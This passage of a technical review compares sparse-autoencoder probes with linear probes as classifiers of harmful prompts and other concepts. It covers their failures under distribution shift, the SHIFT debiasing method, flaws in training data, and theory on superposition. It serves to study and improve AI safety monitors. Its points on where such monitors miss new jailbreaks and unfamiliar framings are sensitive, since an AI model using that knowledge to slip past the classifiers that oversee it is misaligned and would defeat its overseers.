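In 2024, the same team reached a more favorable conclusion after a two-week project on about 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training-set size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. They won on more than 40% of the datasets when 30% of the training labels were wrong, and on more than 60% when even more labels were wrong. The researchers called SAE probes a useful addition to an engineer's toolkit, but withdrew that conclusion in February 2025.

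A 27% win rate sounds useful if an engineer can predict the wins beforehand. The first version did not test this, and it found that SAE probes had their largest losses in the same small-data settings as their largest wins. The quiver test measures whether validation scores can separate the wins from the losses, and on average they could not. The team also found that logistic regression could uncover the same dataset flaws whose discovery had first made SAE latents look valuable.

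Kantamneni and colleagues then tried to explain why Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had found an advantage for SAE latents. Anthropic's latents had won consistently only with max-pooling, whereas Kantamneni's team had used only the last token. SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of the datasets using the last token, and on 19.6% using max-pooled latents and k = 128.

The comparison behind the 19.6% is lopsided, because the SAE probe draws on the whole text and the baseline on one token. Anthropic had pooled the raw activations as well, by taking the highest value of each dimension. But a single dimension of raw activations usually has no meaning of its own, so its maximum over a text isn't very informative, and in the re-test this kind of pooling worked poorly. The team built a stronger baseline that learns two vectors, q and v. If x_t is the activation vector on token t, the score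 of the text is

score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q)

The weights a_t add up to 1. Training adjusts q so that the tokens that matter get most of the weight, and v so that the weighted sum separates the classes. If the only evidence in a long message is one sentence in the middle, this probe can put most of its weight on that sentence without an SAE to find it.

The team then used validation scores to choose between pooled and last-token versions of both the SAE probes and the baseline, and the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. These percentages come from a small number of datasets. The researchers describe a random sample of 60, but 46 is the only sample size up to 60 that gives all three percentages, with 1, 9 and 4 wins. If the sample was 46, the stronger baseline cut the SAE probes' wins from nine to four.

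This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between pooled latents and unpooled activations, but it doesn't refute Anthropic's result. Kantamneni and colleagues did not have Anthropic's dataset, and they say it could be one of the few datasets on which SAE probes do perform better.

### Toxic text, unanswerable questions and images

The same objection applies to Gallifant and colleagues (2025), who reported in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related tasks. One task was detecting toxic text across languages, which is a real distribution shift. They pooled latents over tokens, turned each latent into an on-off value, and gave the classifier the whole dictionary instead of a selected few latents. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the baseline probes used a single token. They also tried the on-off step in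 their own pooled experiments and found that it made the SAE probes worse. Pooling therefore probably explains at least part of the reported advantage, and a comparison with an attention-pooled baseline would show how much. Using the entire dictionary also loses the short, readable list of latents that made SAE probes attractive.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested a more abstract concept, namely whether a prompt gives the model enough to answer a question. The concept takes very different forms. A passage about a beer pump may not mention when its inventor was born, or an equation may contain an undefined variable. A question about someone's age is answerable if the model knows the celebrity, but not if the person isn't famous.

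*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* searched a dictionary of 131,000 latents for the single latents that best separated 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a standard collection of passages and questions, and trained a linear probe on the same collection. On new SQuAD questions, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and the linear probe about 90%. The ranking was much less stable on other datasets. Both methods did well on the equations at layer 31 but considerably worse at layer 20. A few latents matched the linear probe on another set of passage questions. Some latents did fairly well on the celebrity questions, where the linear probe did badly, but the latents did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. The paper's conference abstract describes the latents' transfer as ranging from almost random to better than the linear probe.

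These results show that a latent can generalize better than a linear probe, but an operator would have trouble using this. Heindrich and colleagues compared several top latents with one linear probe, so the latents had more chances to win on each new dataset, and nobody could have picked the best one from the SQuAD scores. Layer 20 had good latents for the celebrity questions, the equations and the yes-or-no questions, but the search on SQuAD did not find them. Combining more latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets. Accuracy also depends on a threshold fitted to SQuAD, so some of the erratic transfer may come from a shift in the scores that left their ranking of examples intact.

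The linear probe also fails in some cases, so winning most comparisons does not make a baseline reliable. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a geometric reason to expect both methods to have trouble with new combinations of familiar concepts. If a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, a boundary that is flat in concept space can be curved in activation space, where a linear probe can only draw flat boundaries.

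One result on images is closer to what advocates of SAEs had predicted for language. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) found that SAE features did better on shifted images than the vision model's original embeddings, the vectors it computes to summarize an image. But in *SwordBench* (2026), logistic regression on SAE features often lost to more flexible classifiers on skin-lesion photographs and celebrity faces, while ordinary linear probes did about as well as those classifiers. The *SwordBench* figures measure how well a probe separates images that have an attribute from images that lack it, so they don't contradict the finding on shifted images. They make it less likely, though, that SAE features are simply a better representation for images.

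### Newer autoencoders

These studies all tested particular SAEs, and researchers keep designing new ones. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs, dating from October 2023 to December 2024, on a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant, and results varied far more across datasets than across designs.

They had also suggested testing probes where the true features are known, since nobody knows which concepts a language model uses. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) does this with artificial activations built from known features. Logistic regression recovered the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, where F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score and 1 is perfect. The best SAE design reached about 0.88. The gap appears even though the right features exist by construction, which points to how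 SAEs learn as the cause. But the probes had many correct labels to train on and the test involved no distribution shift, conditions that were expected to favor supervised probes.

In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tested a Matryoshka SAE, a recent design that nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, on the same eight shifted datasets. When words always occur together, an SAE can merge their concepts into one latent. To break up such pairs, they replaced a random 30% of the words in the training text with "...". This raised the average AUC on the shifted datasets by 1.48% for Pythia-160M, a very small model, and by 2.4% for Gemma-2-2B. Linear probes on the raw activations still did better on both models.

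The 2.4% gain is an average over only eight datasets. If it means 2.4 points of AUC, an improvement of about 19 points on one dataset would be enough to produce it. The researchers also reported the gain for only one setting, a dictionary of 4,096 latents with about 20 active on each token. This SAE is far sparser than the one in the original shift test, and the earlier work found that sparser SAEs make worse probes. Masked training may therefore have fixed a weakness that would be smaller in a less sparse SAE.

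The latest run on all 113 datasets, from October 2026, is in *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026). The paper introduces an SAE that applies a learned transformation to the activations, then selects latents only by how closely their directions match the result. On SAEBench, whose probing test has 36 classification tasks, it beat the older SAEs it was compared with. On the 113 datasets it beat them only marginally, and with a larger dictionary a Matryoshka SAE did better at one of the two layers.

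Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues nevertheless write that improved SAEs, including theirs, have answered earlier objections such as poor performance under distribution shift. Their experiments don't support that. They ran the 113 datasets only under standard conditions, without shifted test sets. The raw-activation baseline in their plots is also weak, because it can use only as many individual dimensions as the SAE probe uses latents, at most 32 in the SAEBench tests. Information in raw activations is usually spread over many dimensions, and the linear probes that beat SAEs in the earlier studies could use all of them.

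## Does it help if someone reads the features and removes the misleading ones?

In those studies, an algorithm chose the latents for the SAE probes, so the comparisons did not draw on human interpretation. A person can read the latents a classifier relies on and remove those unrelated to the task before any unfamiliar data arrive.

### A profession classifier that learned gender

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a method called SHIFT, short for spurious human-interpretable feature trimming. They tested it on a classifier that had to tell professors from nurses in Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier that detected only gender would get every example right. The test set had equal numbers of male professors,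 female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so the same classifier would score 50% there.

The classifier was a linear probe on Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters. The probe used activations averaged over all the tokens of a biography. SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each latent in the model contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and keep the latents that matter most. This left 67.
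2. Read them. For each latent, the researchers looked at the passages of general text on which it was most active, and at the words whose probability changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Some of these, for example, promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies.

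The estimate in step 1 comes from a causal quantity. For a latent a and a biography x,

effect of a on x = m(x with a set to 0) − m(x), where m(x) = −log(probability the classifier gives the correct label)

If the classifier normally gives the correct profession a probability of 0.9, and 0.6 with the latent set to zero, the latent's effect is about 0.41. Rerunning the model once for every latent would take too long, so the researchers approximated the effects from gradients, which measure how m responds to small changes in each latent.

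The table gives the preprint's results on the balanced test set, in percent. "Matches gender" is how often the classifier's answer agrees with the person's gender, and 50 is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original probe | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
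| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 latents removed, chosen using balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Probe trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Because the four groups are the same size, the first two columns imply that the original probe was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, and about 25% of the time on female professors and male nurses. SHIFT with retraining brought these figures to about 95% and 91%.

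The concept bottleneck probe is the baseline most comparable to SHIFT because it also needs no balanced labels. Its only inputs are the similarities between a biography's activations and the vectors of a set of concepts. SHIFT did better than this probe, and also better than removing 55 individual neurons, even though the researchers used balanced labels to pick the neurons. They had planned to run SHIFT on neurons but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them.

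The retraining result is the most important evidence on whether the method works as intended. The probe was retrained on the same biased biographies, where gender predicts profession perfectly, so it could easily have relearned gender. It mostly didn't, which means that zeroing 55 latents had removed so much gender information from the activations that what remained was no longer useful to the probe.

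### Deleting the gendered words instead

The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes a much simpler method, which deletes pronouns, possessives and gendered honorifics from the biased biographies and then trains an ordinary linear probe on the remaining text. On layer 1 of the same model, the probe identified 93.7% of professions correctly, with 89.2% in the worst group. That is slightly better than SHIFT with retraining, and the method needs no SAE.

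The critics also looked at where SHIFT's gain came from. Ten of the 55 removed latents belonged to the SAE on the model's embedding layer. That layer represents each token before the model does any processing, so latents there can respond only to particular words or word pieces.

| Latents set to zero | Correct profession | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 55 | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Only the 10 at the embedding layer | 85.6 | 72.3 |
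| Only the other 45 | 84 | 58.5 |

So removing latents for words like "she" was enough to get most of the benefit. On a different model, the critics trained a probe on the embeddings alone, deleted the gendered words, and scored 92.7%. A probe trained on the same embeddings with balanced labels scored 89%, though the critics attributed the lower score to the random seed. Knowing which words appear in a biography is evidently almost enough to tell nurses from professors.

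The 93.7% makes the comparison look slightly more one-sided than it is. On layer 4, which SHIFT used, deleting words gave 86.5%, less than either version of SHIFT. Someone with only biased biographies would have had no balanced labels to show that layer 1 was the better choice. The 45 later latents raised the worst group from 24.4% to 58.5% without the embedding layer, so SHIFT did more than delete words.

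A comment under the post accepts the main criticism. The experiment did show that SHIFT works as intended, in the sense that the classifier doesn't simply recover the removed information, but the word-deletion result refutes the claim that SHIFT beats simpler methods. The commenter worries that SHIFT may have worked here only because it amounted to word deletion, in which case it would fail wherever word deletion fails. The commenter sees "very weak evidence" that it would work more generally.

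SHIFT still has one advantage over deleting gendered words, because a person reading 67 latents could discover that gender is the problem without knowing it in advance.

### A language model as the reader

Kantamneni and colleagues used language models to read latents, which is slow to do by hand. They took three of their shifted datasets on which SAE probes had done badly. For each one, they selected the eight latents that differed most between the two classes. One language model described each latent, and another, OpenAI's o1, ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. They then compared a probe on all eight latents with probes on only the top-ranked ones. If some of the eight were misleading, a probe on fewer latents should do better on shifted data.

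For the "living room" task, o1 ranked a latent for mentions of living rooms first and one for materials used in scientific experiments last. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on the translated prompts by 0.024. On the dataset about whether one text entails another, keeping a single latent raised the AUC by 0.052.

The task in the third dataset is to predict whether a historical figure was a politician. The preprint states that the AUC "increases by 0.077 after pruning" and then concludes that the task requires all eight latents. That conclusion follows only if the AUC fell, so "increases" is probably an error. If so, the three AUC changes add up to almost exactly zero.

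Even the two clear gains are small. The living-room latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts and 0.64 on translated ones, so the pruned probe was still far from usable. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that spurious latents were not the main reason SAE probes lost accuracy under shift. The test also favored pruning, because the researchers told o1 what the shift would be and asked it to give lower ratings to latents that the shift would make misleading. An operator choosing latents seldom knows what shift to expect.

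Pruning latents by their descriptions also depends on the descriptions being right. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a careful reader would have thrown it out. This is less of a danger in SHIFT, where people looked at each latent's examples and effects, but that takes much more work per latent.

### Finding flaws in the training data

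Reading latents can also reveal flaws in the training data, which developers can then fix instead of changing the classifier. Several teams have found previously missed cues this way.

| What the latents revealed | Data | What a simpler method found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests for academic formatting marked a prompt as harmless | Prompts about bioweapons | Polite phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", a much weaker cue |
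| Question marks and closing brackets separated harmless from harmful prompts | Prompts with and without harmful intent | Not tested |
| A final period marked a text as machine-written | ChatGPT and human writing | The same cue |
| Many sentences had the wrong label | Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | The same problem |

The academic-formatting case favors latents most. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their classifier gave a large negative weight to a latent that was active on phrases about word counts and italic headers. It was active in 10 to 15% of the examples in three of their synthetic datasets, mostly harmless ones. This led them to the formatting requests that fooled both kinds of classifier. They then looked for a similar weakness without the SAE, using the raw-activation dimensions with the largest weights, and found the expressions of thanks. When they added those to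 harmful prompts, the classifier still flagged the great majority correctly.

Single dimensions of raw activations are a weak baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues used a better one, an ordinary linear probe, when classifying texts as written by ChatGPT or by a person. One latent with an AUC of 0.82 was active mainly on periods, and when the researchers checked, the ChatGPT texts tended to end in a period and the human ones in a space. They then ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text. Its scores were highest on punctuation, so it would have led them to the same flaw in the data.

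Smith and colleagues were referring to this method when they said they could probably have found their formatting cues without SAEs. Marks considers it a form of interpretability too, because someone examines what the probe's direction means. If so, its success is a reason to doubt that SAEs are needed, but not that reading a classifier helps.

The grammar data show a subtler difference between the two methods. A single latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical text kept disagreeing with the labels, and many of the sentences in dispute really were ungrammatical. A logistic regression trained on the faulty labels disagreed with them in many of the same places. To estimate how many labels were wrong, Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority contradicted the original label on 25%. (When the dataset's creators had native speakers check it,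 the disagreement was 13%, so some of the 25% may be the models' mistakes.)

On the sentences whose labels the vote contradicted, the single latent agreed with the vote most often, a probe on 128 latents came second, and logistic regression was well behind. Across all sentences, the three did about equally well, so the latent must have done worse than logistic regression on the sentences whose labels were right. A probe on one latent has too few parameters to fit much of either the labeling errors or the finer points of grammar.

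Latents have some practical advantages for this work. A probe's score combines everything the probe uses, so its highest-scoring texts tend to reveal only the strongest cue, while a list of latents can reveal several. Public websites already host descriptions of many latents. Smith and colleagues also point out that the flaw is in the data, not the model, so a developer can inspect a dataset using a small model that has SAEs and then train a probe on a larger model that has none.

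Removing a misleading cue doesn't always improve the scores. When Bricken and colleagues zeroed the academic-formatting latent and retrained, the classifier did worse on most of their test sets and about the same on the human-written prompts. Several of the synthetic test sets contained the same link between formatting and harmlessness, so a classifier that used the cue did better on them. A developer relying on those scores would have undone the repair. Smith and colleagues cleaned their data instead, which they presume helped the linear probe too, so an SAE can be useful even in a project whose final detector doesn't use it.

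### Concepts that no data isolate

Developers may not need to edit the classifier if they can fix the data, but Marks argues for SHIFT in situations where they can't. He is impressed that people who know about the gender cue can remove it without labeled data that separate gender from profession. The only other technique he knows of that can do this is the concept bottleneck, which he also considers a form of interpretability. He doesn't consider the discovery of the cue impressive, and isn't sure that interpretability is useful for discovering such cues at all.

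Marks and colleagues give two reasons why such data might not exist. First, examples of different classes may come from different sources, for instance if every scan of a sick patient came from one hospital and every scan of a healthy patient from another. Second, when developers train a language model on human ratings, people may be able to rate answers reliably only on easy questions. In that case, "the rater approves" and "the answer is good" fit the ratings equally well.

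The Bias in Bios experiment supports the objection, raised in the discussion of DeepMind's results, that developers could usually get such data if they put as much effort into collecting it as into interpretability. Marks and colleagues had balanced biographies but withheld them to simulate not having any. Anyone who knew that gender was the problem could also have looked for biographies of male nurses, or written some.

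The objection is weaker for the rater example. A developer can write easy questions that raters get wrong and that have known answers, but the worry is about hard questions, where nobody can tell when the raters are wrong. A classifier trained on easy questions to separate approval from correctness would face a distribution shift when applied to hard ones. SHIFT would avoid that only if the SAE had separate latents for "the rater will like this" and "this is true", and a reader could tell them apart.

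When the critics published their post, they knew of no research that separated concepts of this kind, such as flattery and correctness in the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. Researchers had separated pairs less relevant to safety, such as the sentiment of a product review and the type of product. Later methods in the style of SHIFT had used harder datasets than Bias in Bios, with results that the critics call promising but still fairly artificial. They suggest using SHIFT to improve a probe for deception, since no list of words would identify a lie.

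Marks said the word-deletion result lowered his confidence that SHIFT would work on harder tasks. He still thinks interpretability could solve this problem and that almost no other technique has a chance.

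## Why do sparse-feature probes lose accuracy under shift?

Removing misleading latents recovered only a little of the accuracy that SAE probes lose on unfamiliar data, so most of the loss must have other causes. The SAE may discard information the probe needs, its latents may respond to something narrower than the label, or the label may be too complicated for a few latents to express. Smith and colleagues suspect that several causes acted together in their test. Better training could repair an SAE that discards information or lacks the right latents, but it would not help if harmful intent isn't a combination of a few concepts.

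### What the reconstruction leaves out

Training an SAE minimizes the squared reconstruction error on the activations while keeping the number of active latents small. This objective does not depend on what a probe will later be used to predict. If the direction a harm probe relies on carries a thousandth of the variance in the activations, the SAE can drop it with almost no increase in its training loss.

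The probe on DeepMind's SAE reconstructions lost about 0.002 of AUC on new data from the same source but 0.04 to 0.05 on shifted data. A likely reason is that the training data contains redundant cues, although the team did not test this. Harmful and harmless training prompts differ in many ways at once, so a probe can lose several cues and still separate them. A new jailbreak removes some of the remaining cues, and the probe then needs the ones the SAE dropped.

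Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap for probes on the latents, but cut the loss on shifted data by only about a fifth. The chat data seem to have given the SAE better latents for harm without restoring much of the missing information.

Researchers usually judge an SAE by the share of variance it explains, which can hide a large loss. In many language models, a few activation dimensions take enormous values on certain tokens, so a single direction accounts for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that an SAE reproduces this direction almost perfectly. If the direction's share of the variance is w, then

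unexplained share of everything else ≈ (unexplained share of the total) / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, where w is about 99.9%, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the remainder unexplained.

The problem is much milder in Gemma-2-9B, whose chat version DeepMind used. Its dominant direction accounts for about 70% of the variance, so the usual score understates the error in the other directions by a factor of about three. Delisle and Tan also tried removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. This cut the error in the other directions by 33.9% for Qwen but by less than 5% for the other models they tested, so I doubt it would have closed DeepMind's gap.

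### Latents that are narrower than the label

The "living room" latent, nearly perfect on English prompts but poor on French ones, failed in a different way. Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was more active on the English phrase than on any of the translations, so a probe built on it detects an English phrase. Every training prompt was in English, so the training scores didn't reveal this, and neither did the latent's description, "mentions of living rooms".

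Image models have similar problems. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) notes that a low false-alarm rate on unfamiliar images does not show that a latent detects its concept robustly, because its detection on familiar data may be substantially worse. A latent can also detect a new concept accurately but cover only part of it. On a dataset with ten image classes, a linear classifier on the original representation had an F1 of about 0.998, while the best combinations of SAE features reached 0.897 with one type of SAE and 0.752 with another. The linear classifier had more help from labels and was scored on its training images, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks.

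There is a theoretical case for sparse probes, but the living-room example shows where it stops applying. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) assumes that the true rule depends on at most k of n features and that the learner considers only such rules. It proves that the learned rule transfers to new data if the features used by either rule have about the same distribution there as in training. All other features can change arbitrarily. Searching for the right k features adds only about k log n to the number of training examples needed, so a huge dictionary is not much of a handicap.

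The guarantee doesn't cover translation, because translation changes the distribution of the feature the probe uses. The same paper proves a version for rules that depend on a few directions instead of a few features. That version can also apply to a linear probe, which uses a single direction and needs no dictionary.

Narrow latents may come partly from feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small dictionary breaks into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Larger dictionaries would make worse probes if this continued as they grew, but Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that it doesn't. They assume that a model's activations are sums of a fixed set of basic features, and prove that larger SAEs with the right sparsity recover more of these, starting with the most common. Broad features may disappear at intermediate sizes but should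 return in larger dictionaries, alongside the narrow ones.

They tested this on two models that turn a text into a single summary vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in the 4,000-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. In three hierarchies of broad and narrow concepts, one of them geographical, the two largest dictionary sizes recovered every level best. When they trained dictionaries on five different collections of text, any two shared 26% to 59% of their latents.

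This is a reason to think that a dictionary trained on enough varied text would contain a latent that fires on mentions of living rooms in any language. But the English-only latent came from a dictionary of 131,000 latents, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that varying dictionary size between 16,000 and a million latents hardly affected their probes. The sharing figures also imply that 41% to 74% of the latents in a dictionary have no match in one trained on different text.

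### Labels that a few latents cannot express

Even a perfect dictionary might not contain a good latent for harmful intent. Smith and colleagues point out that the concept is fuzzy and depends on the values of whoever labels the data or writes the labeling rules. The model may have no single concept that matches those rules, in which case the linear probe's direction is a mixture of a great many concepts. If so, they find it surprising that the linear probe generalizes so well.

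I think a probe that combines hundreds of weak cues can lose some of them under shift with less harm than a probe on 20 latents. But the restriction to a few latents cannot explain the whole loss, because DeepMind's reconstruction probe had no such restriction and still lost accuracy.

Some latents represent irrelevant patterns. DeepMind found one for question marks, and Kantamneni and colleagues found one for strings of numbers that predicted, with an AUC of 0.78, whether a headline dated from the Obama administration. Spurious latents probably explain the smallest part of these failures, though, because DeepMind had removed the cues it found from its data and pruning brought only modest gains on the shifted datasets.

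### More concepts than dimensions

*Stop Probing, Start Coding*, by Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, explains the failures with the geometry of activations. A model seems to need far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. It can fit them in by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works because any one text involves only a few of the concepts.

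Suppose a model has m concepts and z lists the strength of each one in a given text, so that most entries are zero. The activations are then

y = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

where a_i is the direction of concept i. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. The first is that the model stores concepts linearly, as in this formula. The second is that a linear probe can read them back out. A probe for concept i with weights b_i computes

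b_i · y = z_i (b_i · a_i) + the sum over every other active concept j of z_j (b_i · a_j)

The last part is interference. If k concepts are active and the total error must stay below ε, each overlap b_i · a_j can be at most about ε/k. The largest overlaps among m random directions in d dimensions are about √(log m / d), so d must be roughly k² log m / ε². Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement of directions can use far fewer dimensions.

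A nonlinear method can avoid this loss by searching for the short list of concepts that explains y. Compressed sensing is the theory of such searches.

| How the concepts are read out | Dimensions needed, up to a constant | With a million concepts, 100 active |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonlinear search | k log(m/k) | about 920 |
| One linear probe per concept | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | about 20,000 |

The last column leaves out constants that could change either number several-fold. Nobody knows how many concepts a real model uses. Still, a typical activation vector has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the search but not for the linear probes.

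The limit applies to reading out every concept accurately at once, but most operators need only one. In simulations with 10,000 concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the concept strengths recovered by linear readouts and the true strengths. The readout for the one concept they were testing still had an AUC of about 0.93 on unfamiliar combinations. The theory is therefore compatible with the score of 0.999 from DeepMind's linear probe.

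### How a linear probe can miss a new combination

The danger under shift comes from combinations of concepts that the training data didn't contain. I made up the following example to show how this happens. Three concepts share two dimensions, with concept 1 stored along (1, 0), concept 2 along (0, 1) and concept 3 along (−0.71, −0.71). A probe has to detect concept 1. Its training examples contain either concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3, all at full strength, and the probe's boundary lies midway between the two groups:

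score = 1.71x + 0.71y − 0.71

| Concepts present | Activations (x, y) | In training? | Score | Verdict on concept 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1) | Yes | 1.7 | Present, correct |
| 2 and 3 | (−0.71, 0.29) | Yes | −1.7 | Absent, correct |
| 1 and 3 | (0.29, −0.71) | No | −0.7 | Absent, wrong |

In training, concept 3 appears exactly when concept 1 doesn't, so the probe treats the absence of concept 3 as evidence for concept 1. If each concept had a separate dimension, the same fit would give the new pair a score of zero. Because the directions overlap, the score falls on the wrong side of zero.

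More training data can fix this version, because a different linear rule (x > −0.2) gets all three pairs right. Barin-Pacela and colleagues analyze a harder version, in which each concept's strength varies between 0 and 1 and the probe must detect whether concept 1 is above one half. With the directions in my example, the correct boundary is x = 0.5 when concept 2 is also present and x − y = 0.5 when concept 3 is, and no single straight line matches both. If strengths are spread evenly, a probe that uses x = 0.5 is perfect on the training pairs but catches only about 35% of the cases it should flag in the new pair.

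Searching for a short explanation gets the new pair right, because concepts 1 and 3 at full strength are the only mixture of at most two concepts with positive strengths that produces (0.29, −0.71). A familiar dangerous topic in an unfamiliar role-play could be a real case of this kind.

### A fixed encoder or a fresh search

An SAE doesn't run such a search. Its encoder is a single matrix multiplication followed by a threshold, and it applies the same formula to every input. Training tunes the formula to the combinations of concepts in the training text. The alternative, called sparse coding, starts from scratch for each input. Given a dictionary D, it looks for the strengths h that minimize

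½‖y − Dh‖² + λ × (the sum of the absolute values of h)

by repeatedly adjusting all the strengths and setting the small ones to zero. The answer depends only on the input, the dictionary and λ, the size of the penalty for using many concepts.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated artificial activations from 50 to 10,000 known concepts, with ten active at a time. During training, the target concept occurred only with concepts from one half of the list, and in the shifted test only with concepts from the other half. Sparse coding with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on the shifted test however many concepts there were, so the problem is solvable in principle. When sparse coding also had to learn the dictionary, it was more accurate than a linear probe with up to 500 concepts (92% against 83%), but less accurate with more. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over raw activations.

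One group of researchers attributes the loss to the dictionary that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns. When they kept an SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with sparse coding, the correlation with the true concepts stayed between roughly 0.15 and 0.4. Sparse coding that had learned its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. Many of the SAE's directions pointed the wrong way, and no search can find a concept whose direction is missing from the dictionary. With 5,000 concepts, even an SAE designed to activate exactly ten latents chose the wrong ones about 97% of the time.

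I don't think this rules out the encoder as a cause. In an appendix to the paper, replacing the encoder closed part of the gap, mostly on unfamiliar combinations. Sparse coding with a poor dictionary did about equally badly on familiar and unfamiliar combinations, while the SAEs did noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. In a toy case with three concepts, a larger encoder made the SAE nearly perfect on the pairs it had seen, but it then represented every example of the unseen pair as one of the familiar pairs. So a bad dictionary may explain why SAEs recover concepts poorly in general, and the fixed encoder may explain part of the extra loss under shift.

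The researchers then tried sparse coding on two real models, using eight text-classification datasets.

| Average accuracy (%) | Linear probe | SAE latents | Sparse coding, own dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 92.21 | 92.21 | 92.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62 | 94.63 | 95.79 |

On Gemma, sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six. Its average lead over the linear probe was 0.17 points on both models, or fewer than two extra correct answers per thousand, and it takes hundreds of steps per input, while an SAE encoder takes one. These tests were also in-distribution. The researchers note that no public benchmark of natural text holds out known combinations of concepts, so their explanation of failure under shift still rests on artificial data.

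### Using an SAE on a different model or different data

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so developers often apply an existing one to a model that has changed since. *Gemma Scope* (2024) tested SAEs trained on base models, which only continue text, on the chat models derived from those base models. Replacing a chat model's activations with a base-model SAE's reconstruction worsened next-token predictions only slightly more than using an SAE trained on the chat model, although the base-model SAE had higher reconstruction error. The paper speculates that chat training mostly re-weights existing features and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token.

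Features that have little effect on next-token prediction can be very important for safety. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also found that base and chat-tuned SAEs had similar effects on a Gemma model's predictions. But the chat-tuned SAE more accurately reconstructed the direction associated with refusing a request, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.98 versus 0.86 for the base SAE. At 0.86, about 26% of the reconstruction's squared length is orthogonal to the original direction, compared with about 4% at 0.98.

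The effect of shift can also depend on how deep the layer is in the network. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. SAEs trained on the base model worked about as well on the instruction-tuned model as SAEs trained for that model, except at the deepest layer tested.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied DeepMind's public SAEs to models after deleting some of their weights to save computation. For a Gemma 3 model with a billion parameters, the unexplained variance rose from 1.1% to 2.4% when a pruning method called Wanda deleted half the weights. Deleting the half with the smallest values instead raised it to 7.7% and reduced the average number of active latents from 11.4 to 4.5. The paper concludes that developers who prune moderately with Wanda can keep their existing SAEs. I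 would want to see a probe tested on shifted data first, because DeepMind's reconstructions also seemed nearly harmless until the prompts changed.

Changing only the prompts also alters which latents respond. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied six kinds of change to 1,000 English prompts, including to their surrounding context and punctuation. Latents selected for their response to a change moved in the same direction on new variants 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for random sets of the same size. Because these shifts are so consistent, a developer could identify the latents a particular framing affects and exclude them from a probe, but only for framings the developer has thought of.

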